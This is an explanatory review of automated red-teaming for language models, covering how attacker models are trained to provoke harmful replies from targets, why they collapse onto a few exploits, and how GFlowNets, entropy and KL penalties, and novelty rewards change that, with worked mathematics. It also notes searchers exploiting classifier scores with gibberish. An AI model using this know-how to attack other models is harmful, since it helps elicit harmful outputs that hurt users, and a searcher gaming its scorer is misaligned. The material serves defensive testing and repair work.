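# Reward-proportional sampling and reward maximization in the search for rare model failures

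## Searching for rare failures in AI models

Automated red-teaming uses one AI model to find inputs that make another behave badly, so that developers can fix the faults. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the term "red-teaming" to the 1960s, when the United States military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. Much current work concerns language models, where the inputs are text and the bad behavior might be an insulting reply or leaked personal data. Engineers run the same kind of search on simulated cars and aircraft, where the inputs are disturbances in the surroundings, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

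If training rewards the searching model only for provoking bad behavior, the model tends to find one way to do so and repeat it with small variations. The search can then score well while finding few distinct failures. Several families of methods aim to find more kinds of failure. They differ in what they train or select for, and it is not obvious which of their parts are responsible for any increase in variety.

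### The search loop

The loop has three components. The target is the model under test (many papers call it the "victim"). The searcher, or "attacker", proposes inputs. The scorer, usually a classifier, rates how bad the target's response is. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) breaks one turn of the loop into four steps. The searcher writes a prompt, and the target replies. The scorer then takes both texts and returns a number, the reward. Finally, a training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the searcher before the next turn.

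The reward is typically the probability that the scorer assigns to the reply being harmful, so nobody has to label attacks by hand. The searcher only needs to send and receive text, so the method works on targets whose internals the searcher can't access. The reward is noisy because a language model samples its replies, and the same prompt can get a harmful answer once and a refusal the next time. Researchers often average the reward over several replies for this reason.

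Some classifiers also give gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3, which is enough to lead a searcher to produce more of it (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026, *Stable-GFlowNet*). Most systems therefore lower the reward of prompts that are improbable under a reference model, usually the language model from which the searcher started. Natural text is also preferable because simple filters can stop unnatural prompts (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*).

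### From human testers to language models

Before 2022, this work relied heavily on people writing test inputs or templates by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write the test inputs. They cited the chatbot Tay as a cautionary example. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked one, and it took Tay down after users provoked the chatbot into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers.

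In their main experiment, Perez and colleagues targeted a chatbot version of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. Gopher was also the searcher, and a smaller model fine-tuned to recognize offensive replies was the scorer. The simplest method did not train the searcher. Gopher generated half a million ordinary questions for starting a conversation, and the researchers put them to the chatbot. About 3.7% of the questions, or 18,444, drew an offensive reply.

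Perez and colleagues then raised that rate by showing the searcher examples of earlier successes and by fine-tuning it on them, though fine-tuning made its questions somewhat less varied. Reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model by trial and error toward higher reward, raised the rate most. In the most successful setting, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of all the questions contained the word "invisible". The searcher had settled on one successful line of questioning, even though the training penalized departures from the starting model to prevent this. With a stronger penalty, the RL questions were about as varied and as effective as questions from paid human testers, but no method was best for both variety and effectiveness.

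Human testing also continued, and Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released 38,961 attacks by human testers on models of three sizes. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. When a model is better behaved, people searching for failures have fewer successful attacks to learn from.

### Two senses of "rare"

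A failure can be rare in the sense that users seldom encounter it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behavior that appears once in a million queries will almost certainly be absent from a thousand-query test but will appear about a thousand times in a billion queries. Jones and colleagues therefore sample many replies to each query to measure its "elicitation probability", the chance that a reply shows the behavior. They find many queries for which this probability is small but not zero, so a single reply would usually make the query look safe.

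A failure can also be rare in the sense that a search has trouble reaching it. Reward guides a searcher only when nearby inputs already earn some. A target model with good safety training answers most prompts harmlessly, so reward gives the searcher no direction in large regions of the prompt space. Early success also hinders the search. Yun and colleagues observe that searchers exploit superficial phrasings that score well and then fail to progress toward vulnerabilities that are harder to discover, even when the training objective favors diversity.

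How often a search finds a failure can differ from how often it occurs in deployment. An algorithm may easily find a meaningless string of characters that no real user would ever enter. It is more worrying when a search rarely finds a failure that is common in deployment. Perez and colleagues warn that a model that generates tests inherits the biases of its training text, so it writes more about some groups and topics than others. Because a failure that appears in only a few generated tests may be more common in deployment, they advise examining small groups of failures as well as large ones.

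### Why a thousand copies of one exploit are a poor result

Developers commonly repair a target model by safety fine-tuning, which means training it on harmful prompts paired with refusals. The target can then learn only from the prompts that the search found. In a comparison by Kwon and colleagues, a searcher trained with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, succeeded with about 92% of 1,024 prompts, but the successful prompts fell into only about three groups. A developer using those prompts would have hundreds of examples of about three faults and no information about the rest.

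Failures found by a narrow search are still useful for repairing a model. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned four targets on prompts from several search methods and then attacked them with all the methods. Without fine-tuning, the targets withstood about 40% of attacks on average. Fine-tuning on prompts from REINFORCE, a basic reward-maximizing algorithm, raised that to 81%, and prompts from their own diversity-seeking method raised it to 99.7%. A narrow search can therefore provide much of the improvement, but about a fifth of attacks still succeeded, which is a lot for a deployed model.

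Repetition also makes the search more vulnerable to the classifier's errors. If the classifier wrongly flags one kind of reply as a failure and the searcher has collected only that kind, every finding is a false alarm. When the findings are varied, a single such error is less likely to invalidate them all. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument about drug discovery, where chemists use a cheap simulated test in place of an expensive laboratory one and need varied candidates because the simulated test may mislead them.

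A failure mode is a group of inputs that produce a failure in the same way. When a searcher's output shrinks to one or a few failure modes, this is usually called mode collapse, and it remains a problem. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), RL made the searcher more effective, but its successful attacks were on average slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. Among the trained searchers, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied, so greater effectiveness does not always come with less variety. An extra reward for diversity helped in some runs and caused collapse in others. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) examines whether updating the target during training keeps the searcher varied. The updates delayed the narrowing, but the arms of the experiment had converged by iteration 24.

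### Three aims

Whether it matters that a search keeps finding the same failure depends on what the findings are for. Engineers who test vehicles and aircraft use the term falsification for the search for any disturbance that makes the system violate a stated safety requirement. One counterexample is enough. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains that random search becomes inefficient or hopeless when counterexamples are rare, so engineers guide the search with a measure of how close each trial came to failure. Reward maximization suits falsification well because repeated findings don't matter after the first success.

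Repairing a model requires finding many kinds of failure, and that search has no natural end. Corso and colleagues discuss coverage measures, which track how much of the space of possible trials or situations a search has visited. One rule they describe is to stop testing when more trials hardly increase coverage.

A decision about whether to release or certify a system may instead depend on how probable failure is. Estimating that probability requires a model of how often each input occurs in use, which neither of the other aims strictly needs. A trained searcher's success rate does not measure it. The Gopher chatbot, for example, failed on 3.7% of one set of questions and over 40% of another, and neither figure is the failure rate that users would have encountered. One way to estimate the probability is importance sampling, which oversamples dangerous inputs and then weights each failure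 to correct for the oversampling.

These aims compete for the same computing budget. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), a falsification method usually converges on one failure, often the most likely or most severe, and leaves other possible failures unexplored. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also presents falsification and probability estimation as separate techniques.

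### Five ways to direct the search

Reward maximization trains the searcher to make its average reward as high as possible. This is the standard objective of reinforcement learning, and Perez and colleagues applied it to red-teaming one language model with another. The objective does not favor finding a second exploit over reusing the best one.

Reward-proportional sampling trains the searcher to produce each input with probability proportional to its reward, so an input that scores half as high should appear half as often. The main tool is the GFlowNet, or generative flow network, which builds an object step by step. Bengio, Jain and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for designing molecules. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) explains that older sampling methods approach the desired distribution through a long chain of trial objects, whereas a GFlowNet does the difficult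 computation during training and then produces each sample in one pass.

Entropy-regularized RL adds a bonus to the ordinary RL reward for randomness in the searcher's choices. The idea grew out of work in the 2000s that treated control as probabilistic inference. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) extended it to expressive neural networks in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* and tested it on simulated swimming and walking robots. They aimed to learn all the ways to do a task, not only the best one. Lee and colleagues note that GFlowNets are equivalent to this kind of RL when generating text. This makes it harder to attribute a good result to the GFlowNet objective alone.

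Novelty search selects candidates for being unlike earlier ones and ignores their reward. The method comes from evolutionary computation, where algorithms improve a population of candidates through random variation and selection. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) write that novelty search does well on "deceptive" problems, where reaching a good solution requires going through bad ones, but does poorly when the range of possible behaviors is very large.

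Quality-diversity search seeks both high scores and variety by keeping the best candidate found in each of many categories. Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites algorithm sorts candidates into a grid by features the user chooses, such as a robot's height and weight, and replaces the candidate in a cell only when a new one scores higher. In red-teaming, each cell might combine a topic with a style of attack.

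### How researchers score the results

Attack success rate is the share of the searcher's inputs that the scorer counts as producing a failure, commonly those that score above 0.5. A searcher can reach nearly 100% by repeating a single exploit, so *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for also tracking the distribution of attacks.

Two common measures of variety use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embedding distance is the average distance between the embeddings of pairs of the searcher's inputs. The number of clusters is how many groups an algorithm forms when it puts similar inputs together, and it depends on how similar two inputs must be to share a group. Kwon and colleagues count clusters among successful inputs only and call the count "unique attacks".

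Transfer to other targets is the success rate of the same inputs against models that were not used in the search. In the cross-attack test, researchers train a copy of the target to resist the inputs found by one method, then attack it with inputs found by another. They also run the test with the methods swapped. If method A's inputs still break a target trained to resist method B's, but B's inputs can't break a target trained to resist A's, then A has found weaknesses that B missed.

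## What each training objective converges to

A searcher amounts to a probability distribution over inputs. A training objective gives each such distribution a value, and the distribution with the highest value shows how varied the searcher's inputs would be if training worked perfectly. Better training can't widen a narrow optimum, but if the optimum is broad and the searcher still repeats itself, the training process is at fault.

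Below, R(x) is the reward for input x, and π(x) is the probability that the searcher produces it. Sums run over all possible inputs.

### Plain maximization

The average reward is Σ π(x)R(x). An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so a searcher that maximizes it puts all its probability on the inputs with the highest reward. If only one input has the highest reward, the searcher produces that input every time.

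Reward maximization doesn't distinguish among inputs that tie for the highest reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyzes the common case in which a checker scores each output 1 or 0. A searcher that repeats one successful output averages a score of 1, as does one that spreads its probability over every successful output. Which one training produces depends on the starting point and the algorithm.

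### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Its formula is H(π) = −Σ π(x) log π(x), which is zero for a searcher that always produces the same input and largest when all inputs are equally likely. Entropy-regularized RL maximizes

Σ π(x)R(x) + βH(π),

where β sets the size of the bonus. To find the optimum, consider the distribution

p(x) = exp(R(x)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(R(x)/β).

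Z is the partition function, the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the formula gives R(x) = β log p(x) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β Σ π(x) log(π(x)/p(x)).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, written KL(π‖p). It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Because Z doesn't depend on the searcher, the objective is highest exactly when π equals p.

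Red-teaming systems more often penalize distance from the reference model. If q(x) is the probability of x under the reference model, they subtract β KL(π‖q) from the average reward instead of adding βH(π). The same steps then give

p(x) = q(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z.

The entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference model makes all inputs equally likely.

Both optima give some probability to every input the reference model could produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that KL and entropy regularization prevent mode collapse. That is true only in a narrow sense, because a nonzero probability can be as small as one in a trillion.

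When prompts score 1 for success and 0 for failure, the factor exp(R(x)/β) in the KL-penalized optimum is the same for all successful prompts, so they keep the proportions they had under the reference model. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its unsuccessful outputs removed. Suppose 3.7% of the reference model's prompts succeed, as Gopher's did before any training. At β = 0.2, the optimal searcher succeeds about 85% of the time, but with the same mixture of successes. A developer could collect that mixture without training by generating about 27 prompts for each success and discarding the rest. In theory, this kind of training therefore reduces the number of prompts needed per success but does not make the successes more varied.

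### Reward-proportional sampling

A GFlowNet's optimum is p(x) = R(x)/Z, where Z is now the plain sum of all rewards. The obstacle is that nobody can add up the rewards of every possible prompt. *Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced the loss that most GFlowNet work on language models builds on, and it handles the problem by making log Z a number that training adjusts along with the model. A language model writes a prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so π(x) is the product of the token probabilities. The trajectory balance loss for one prompt is then

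(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))².

If the loss is zero for every prompt x, then π(x) equals R(x)/Z. Since probabilities add up to one, the learned Z must equal the sum of rewards over all prompts. A variant of the loss omits Z and instead uses the variance of the other terms across a batch of prompts.

Entropy-regularized RL has the same optimum if the researcher sets β to 1 and uses log R(x) as the reward, because exp(log R(x)) is R(x). The training steps also match if the searcher trains on its own samples. The gradient of the loss for one prompt is 2(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x)) times the gradient of log π(x). Averaged over the searcher's samples, the log Z term cancels, because the probabilities sum to one and so their changes sum to zero. The rest is twice the gradient of KL(π‖R/Z), which entropy-regularized RL also minimizes. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin,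 Morozov et al., 2023) points out that log Z then acts as a baseline, a constant that RL algorithms subtract to reduce noise. *Trajectory balance* reports that its gradient estimates are less noisy than those of the standard RL estimator near the optimum.

A GFlowNet whose reward is q(x) exp(R(x)/β) has exactly the same optimum as KL-penalized RL, so an algorithm's name is a poor guide to how varied its optimum is. In practice, RL researchers usually put the score itself into the objective, while a GFlowNet in effect uses its logarithm. With logarithms, halving the score always has the same effect, so a drop from 0.002 to 0.001 matters as much as one from 1.0 to 0.5, whereas with raw scores the smaller drop hardly matters.

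### Objects with several construction paths

The match between the two methods is this simple only when each object has a single construction path. Text written from left to right has one path, but a molecule can have several because a program can attach the same pieces in different orders. An entropy bonus rewards variety among paths, so each path to an object gets weight R(x), and an object with n(x) paths gets n(x)R(x) in total. A molecule whose three pieces can be attached in any order has six paths, so it is six times as likely as a one-piece molecule with the same reward.

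Tiapkin and colleagues prove that a small change to the rewards removes this bias. The change uses a backward policy, which assigns a probability to each possible way of undoing the last construction step. The RL reward at each step is the logarithm of that step's backward probability, and the reward at the end is log R(x). Each path to x then has weight R(x) times the path's backward probability, which is the product of its steps' backward probabilities. These products add up to one over all paths to x, so x has the intended total weight, R(x). The general trajectory balance loss likewise subtracts the logarithm of the path's backward probability inside the square. For text, there is only one way to undo each step, so that probability is 1 and, as *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) notes, there is no backward policy to learn.

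The original GFlowNet paper compared its method with RL algorithms and found that the RL algorithms sampled from the wrong distribution. Tiapkin and colleagues trace this result to the paper's setup, which gave no rewards for intermediate steps and did not fix the entropy bonus at the required strength of 1. They corrected both problems and trained an RL algorithm called M-DQN on three kinds of task. On artificial grids, it approached the correct distribution faster than GFlowNet losses that used the same fixed backward policy. It found more distinct high-reward molecules than any of the GFlowNet losses, and on bit strings it did about as well as trajectory balance. At least on these tasks, the benefit came from targeting reward-proportional sampling, which ordinary RL methods could also achieve.

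### A worked example

In this example, a target model has four groups of inputs. Ten inputs score 1.0, a hundred score 0.9, a thousand score 0.5, and a million harmless ones score 0.001. The table gives each group's share of samples under five optimal distributions, all without a reference model.

| Group | R | R² | R²⁰ | exp(R/0.1) | exp(R/0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 inputs scoring 1.0 | 0.6% | 2.9% | 45% | 10% | 99.95% |
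| 100 inputs scoring 0.9 | 5.6% | 23.7% | 55% | 37% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 inputs scoring 0.5 | 31% | 73.1% | under 0.01% | 7% | almost 0 |
| 1,000,000 inputs scoring 0.001 | 62.5% | 0.3% | almost 0 | 46% | almost 0 |

Under R, the groups' total rewards are 10, 90, 500 and 1,000, so a searcher that matched this distribution perfectly would waste 1,000 of every 1,600 samples on harmless inputs. Squaring the reward cuts the harmless total to 1 and leaves the medium failures with nearly three quarters of the samples. Raising it to the 20th power almost eliminates both groups. Researchers describe the choice of power as a temperature, with a higher power corresponding to a lower temperature. The last two columns show the optima of entropy-regularized RL with raw scores, which depend just as strongly on β. At β = 0.1, almost half of the samples are harmless, while at β = 0.01 the ten top inputs receive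 nearly all the samples.

Sampling in proportion to reward favors failure modes with many inputs, because a mode's share of the samples is proportional to its number of inputs multiplied by their average reward. An exploit that works in a thousand phrasings is a thousand times as likely to turn up as an equally harmful one that works in only one. Suppose that the ten top inputs are ten different exploits and the thousand medium ones are rewordings of a single exploit. If sampling is proportional to R², that single exploit fills 73% of the samples, while each of the ten gets about 0.3%. This is still much better than settling on one of the ten, because a thousand samples would contain each of them about three times.

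Harmless inputs are a bigger problem in real prompt spaces. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. Even if each gibberish string had a tiny score, together they would account for nearly all of Z. Without a reference model in the reward, the optimal sampler would therefore produce almost entirely gibberish, which gives GFlowNet red-teaming a reason besides readability to include one.

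### What the reference model does to rare failures

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine the KL-penalized optimum by comparing two outputs at a time. Z cancels in the comparison, which leaves

p(x₁)/p(x₂) = q(x₁)/q(x₂) × exp((R(x₁) − R(x₂))/β).

When two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference model. If the reference model gives two equally bad failures probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², the optimal searcher produces the first a million times as often as the second, whatever the value of β. Weakening the penalty to let the searcher move further from the reference model therefore doesn't change this ratio.

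When two inputs have the same reference probability, a small difference in reward can make one far more likely than the other. At β = 0.01, an input that scores 0.1 higher is about 22,000 times as likely. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, it is about 10⁴³ times as likely. Scorers are rarely accurate to within 0.1, so at these settings their errors could determine which failure the searcher converges to.

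If the rarer output scores higher, exactly one value of β makes the two outputs equally likely. In a small simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, GX-Chen and colleagues calculated from the reference probabilities that the more likely output should switch at about β = 0.132. It switched between 0.15 and 0.10, the two nearest settings they tried. Someone balancing many failures would need a different β for each pair.

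Their remedy changes the rewards. It picks a threshold for a good score and, in each batch, takes as its anchor the output that the reference model considers most probable among those above the threshold. Every output x above the threshold then gets the reward

R(a) + β log(q(a)/q(x)),

where a is the anchor. The less natural an output is, the more this adds. In the formula for the optimum, the extra reward cancels q(x) exactly, so that all outputs above the threshold become equally likely. For the two failures above, with the likelier one as anchor and β = 0.01, the rarer one would receive an extra 0.138. Outputs below the threshold keep their old rewards.

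GX-Chen and colleagues first tested this on a language model rewarded for answering either "1" or "2". Under ordinary training, all but one run converged to a single answer. With the correction, many runs produced both about equally often. The results on realistic tasks were more modest. For open-ended questions, the number of distinct answers rose from 3.96 with GRPO, a standard RL algorithm, to 4.14 or 4.62 with two versions of the correction, but an embedding-based measure of diversity showed no gain. In one drug-design task, the correction raised the number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, but the number of structurally different families fell from 67 to 59. The method seems to produce more good outputs without clearly producing more kinds of them. This fits the mathematics, in which the correction evens out the probabilities of individual outputs regardless of how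 they group into modes.

The correction would also have a drawback for red-teamers, because it removes the penalty on gibberish among high-scoring inputs. A million-to-one bias toward natural prompts may even be desirable if the goal is to find failures that ordinary users will run into.

### Does maximizing average reward force a collapse?

When several inputs tie for the top score, plain maximization permits a varied searcher. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training will destroy the variety anyway. They study an idealized learner that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes. It has one adjustable number for each outcome and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do for tokens. Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, so there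 is no sampling noise. If aᵢ is the advantage of outcome i, meaning its reward minus the current average reward, their theorem states that

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

The probabilities on the right-hand side create a feedback loop. A learner tries its common outcomes more often, so they receive more of the updates and become more common still. Two outcomes with identical rewards drift apart if one starts slightly ahead. (The paper's abstract describes the log ratio as changing with the difference in reward alone, which would leave equally good outcomes in balance. The theorem itself is the stronger statement.)

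A case with three outcomes shows how fast this happens. Let two good outcomes have reward 1 and a bad one reward 0. The average reward is p₁ + p₂, which is 1 − p₃, so each good outcome has an advantage of p₃. The drift between them is therefore

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)p₃.

The imbalance grows only while the learner still produces the bad outcome, and it slows as training succeeds. If the two good outcomes start at 30% and 20% and the bad one at 50%, solving the equations shows that the ratio of the good outcomes rises from 1.5 to about 4.8 by the time the bad one has fallen to 1%, and to about 13 when it reaches 0.1%. Getting from 1% to 0.1% takes more than seven times as long as all the training before it. The ratio never stops growing, so the theorem's conclusion holds in the limit. But in the long run the ratio grows only as the square root of training time, whereas Sinha and colleagues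 describe the growth as exponential. The imbalance can be worse in practical algorithms. GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the current group of samples, which makes the drift fade more slowly, and random sampling can add to the imbalance.

Sinha and colleagues also state that their equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties, provided the objective remains expected return. That condition excludes most of the cases the claim appears to cover, because an objective with a bonus is no longer expected return. With an entropy bonus of strength β, each aᵢ in the equation becomes aᵢ − β(log pᵢ + H). Rare outcomes have very negative log probabilities, so this term pushes their probabilities back up. If every outcome starts with some probability, the probabilities stop changing only when they equal exp(R/β)/Z, which makes equally good outcomes equally likely.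 In the three-outcome case with β = 0.1, the good outcomes end with almost exactly half each and the bad one with about 0.002%. An entropy bonus therefore prevents the collapse in the model that Sinha and colleagues analyze, at least between outcomes with equal rewards. When rewards differ slightly and β is small, the optimum itself concentrates on the highest-reward outcomes, for the reasons that GX-Chen and colleagues give.

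Inverse probability scaling divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which training treats as a constant when computing the gradient. This cancels the feedback loop in which more probable outcomes are reinforced more often. The learner then converges to probabilities proportional to reward, the same optimum as a GFlowNet, without having to learn the normalizing constant Z. In practice, the probability has to be estimated by counting how often each outcome occurs in a group of samples, with a lower limit on the estimate to prevent huge rewards.

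On HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid answers, a language model trained with scaled GRPO recovered 44%, 90% and 61% of the valid answers on three types of puzzle, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% with ordinary GRPO. A program can check whether two puzzle answers are identical, but counting identical prompts is less useful because a searcher hardly ever writes the same one twice. Every prompt in a group of 16 would then have a count of one, so the scaling would multiply all rewards by the same number and have no effect. To use the method in red-teaming, developers would have to sort the prompts into failure modes and count the prompts in each mode. The searcher would then sample modes in proportion to reward, and large modes would lose the advantage they have under a GFlowNet.

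Sinha and colleagues also ran two experiments on grids, where a learner moves step by step and collects a reward where it stops. In one, two end points had the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both early on, then went to the end point with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time. Path counts explain part of this imbalance, because a bonus for entropy over whole paths would settle at a ratio of five to one, however strong it was, but the rest must come from the training.

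The other experiment compared GRPO, scaled GRPO and FlowRL, all with entropy bonuses, on a grid with four equally high peaks of reward. FlowRL is a method for training language models that borrows the GFlowNet optimum and its learned Z. GRPO and FlowRL both put most of their probability on a single peak, while scaled GRPO covered all four and came about nine times closer to the correct distribution. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 peaks, scaled GRPO's advantage shrank to about 30%. FlowRL's collapse is the more surprising result because its optimum gives the four peaks equal shares, so evidently a varied optimum doesn't guarantee a varied search. Tiapkin and colleagues found that trajectory balance, which belongs to the same family of methods, did approach the correct distribution on similar grids, so the collapse isn't inevitable for this family.

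### How a GFlowNet can collapse when its optimum does not

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The reverse KL, KL(π‖p), averages over the searcher's own samples, while the forward KL, KL(p‖π), averages over samples from the optimal distribution p. If a searcher leaves out a region that holds a share m of p's probability and matches p's proportions elsewhere, the reverse KL is −log(1 − m) and the forward KL is infinite. In the worked example with reward R, leaving out all 110 inputs that score 0.9 or more gives a reverse KL of just 0.065, so a searcher that had never found any of the worst failures would look nearly perfect by this measure.

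The trajectory balance loss can also be zero while the searcher misses high-reward prompts, if it trains only on its own prompts. For example, the searcher might sample the medium and harmless inputs in proportion to reward and learn a Z of 1,500 instead of the correct 1,600. The loss is then zero on every prompt it produces, and no gradient leads toward the missing top group. If someone adds a prompt from that group, to which the searcher gives a probability of 10⁻¹², the loss on that prompt is about 413, and training would quickly raise its probability.

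Researchers also train GFlowNets off-policy, on inputs from sources other than the current searcher, such as stored successes or a more random version of the searcher. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains that an algorithm that minimizes reverse KL must reweight such inputs to correct for where they came from, and that the weights usually make the gradient very noisy. Trajectory balance needs no reweighting, because its loss is zero at the same optimum whichever inputs it trains on. In the experiments of *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022), off-policy trajectory balance did better than both on-policy trajectory balance and the KL-based methods when the task required exploration. RL also has off-policy algorithms, and the M-DQN that Tiapkin and colleagues used learns from a store of past steps. Comparing a GFlowNet that has stored examples with an RL searcher that doesn't would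 therefore not show which objective is better.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the narrowing of RL-trained models to reverse KL itself in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, and they count FlowRL among the affected methods. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree with the usual form of this argument. If a model is flexible enough to represent the optimal distribution, forward and reverse KL are both zero at that distribution, so fully minimizing either one gives the same result. The choice between them matters when the model can't represent the optimum or when training gets stuck before reaching it.

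Dymetman shows both problems in an example small enough to compute exactly. A model writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three and succeeds if the last token matches the first, as it does in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The model conditions each token only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when it chooses the last. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, training put 97% of the probability on one sequence, although the optimum without this memory limit covers all nine successful sequences. Dymetman then gave the model enough memory to represent that optimum, but it still collapsed when β was small, because optimizing for success early in training concentrated the probability on a single sequence. Starting from a solution trained with a stronger penalty greatly reduced the collapse.

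Minimizing forward KL in the same example produced a model with much more varied outputs, but only 39% of them succeeded, compared with 35% for the reference model. A model that can't represent the ideal distribution may have to produce many failed attempts to cover every success.

Forward KL also requires samples from the optimal distribution, but obtaining those samples is the purpose of the search. Li and colleagues approximate forward KL within each group of samples from the model by matching the samples' relative probabilities to their rewards. This raised a measure of solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9% on a benchmark of hard optimization problems. The method can prevent the loss of solutions that still appear in the model's samples, but it can't restore a solution that no longer appears in any group.

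Off-policy training has a related limit, because a person or another process has to supply the missing inputs. Without that help, a GFlowNet can find new modes only if they resemble the ones it has already found. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in *GFlowNet Foundations* that if the modes shared no structure, a learner would have almost no chance of finding the next one.

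## Novelty rewards in maze navigation and in red-teaming

Novelty search is based on the idea that enough different attempts will eventually include a success, even if reward plays no part in choosing them. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested this idea on simulated robots.

### Novelty search in a maze

In the main experiment, a robot has a fixed time to get from a starting point to a goal. A small neural network steers it, using six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall and four that indicate the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT keeps a population of 250 networks. It breeds new networks from the highest scorers, changes them randomly, and gradually adds neurons and connections.

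In the ordinary version of the search, a network scores higher the closer its robot ends up to the goal. Novelty search changes only the score. It reduces each trial to a behavior description, which here is the robot's final position. The novelty of a trial x is its average distance to the k most similar trials,

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbors of x in the current population and in an archive. A trial enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold when it first appears, and the archive then discourages the search from returning to the same places. The algorithm checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to know when to stop.

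The table gives the number of runs that solved each maze.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

The hard maze has dead ends that come close to the goal, while the real route begins by leading away from it. Robots selected for closeness ended up in the dead ends and did no better than robots selected at random. On the medium maze, novelty search and the ordinary search for closeness both always succeeded, but novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average and the ordinary search needed 56,334. Novelty search also did better at making a two-legged robot walk, averaging 4.04 meters compared with 2.88 for the ordinary search.

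The results depended heavily on which trials counted as different. Novelty search still solved the hard maze when each trial's description recorded only which of 16 large squares the robot ended in, but it took about three times as many trials. When the description was the robot's distance from the goal, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. Under that description, two robots at opposite ends of the maze count as identical if they are equally far from the goal, so the search can miss the start of the right route.

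### When ignoring the reward fails

With two outer walls removed, the robot could wander into an unlimited empty area and always end somewhere new without learning how to get around walls. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5% of runs, which was not significantly better than selecting for closeness to the goal. Novelty search is therefore not necessarily a good choice when selecting for closeness fails.

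Lehman and Stanley conclude that novelty search suits problems in which physical or other constraints limit the possible behaviors. Prompts for a language model are more like the empty area, because a searcher can always write another harmless prompt that nobody has written before. Novelty search also doesn't select for better versions of a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest rewarding novelty and success together, or searching for novelty only among candidates that meet a minimum standard, and red-teamers have since tried both.

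### Curiosity-driven red-teaming

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, kept the harm score and added novelty to it. Their searcher maximizes the average of

R(x) − β log(π(x)/q(x)) − λ log π(x) + B₁(x) + B₂(x).

R(x) is the harm score, and the next two terms are the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. B₁ and B₂ measure novelty by comparing x with every prompt the searcher has written since training began. B₁ is the negative of SelfBLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences x shares with the earlier prompts. B₂ is the negative of the average similarity between x's embedding and those of the earlier prompts. (The published formula uses a sum instead of an average, but the paper treats the term as having the same range as the harm score.) Both novelty terms have a weight of 1, while β is 0.001 and λ is 0.01. For targets that follow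 instructions, another term penalizes gibberish.

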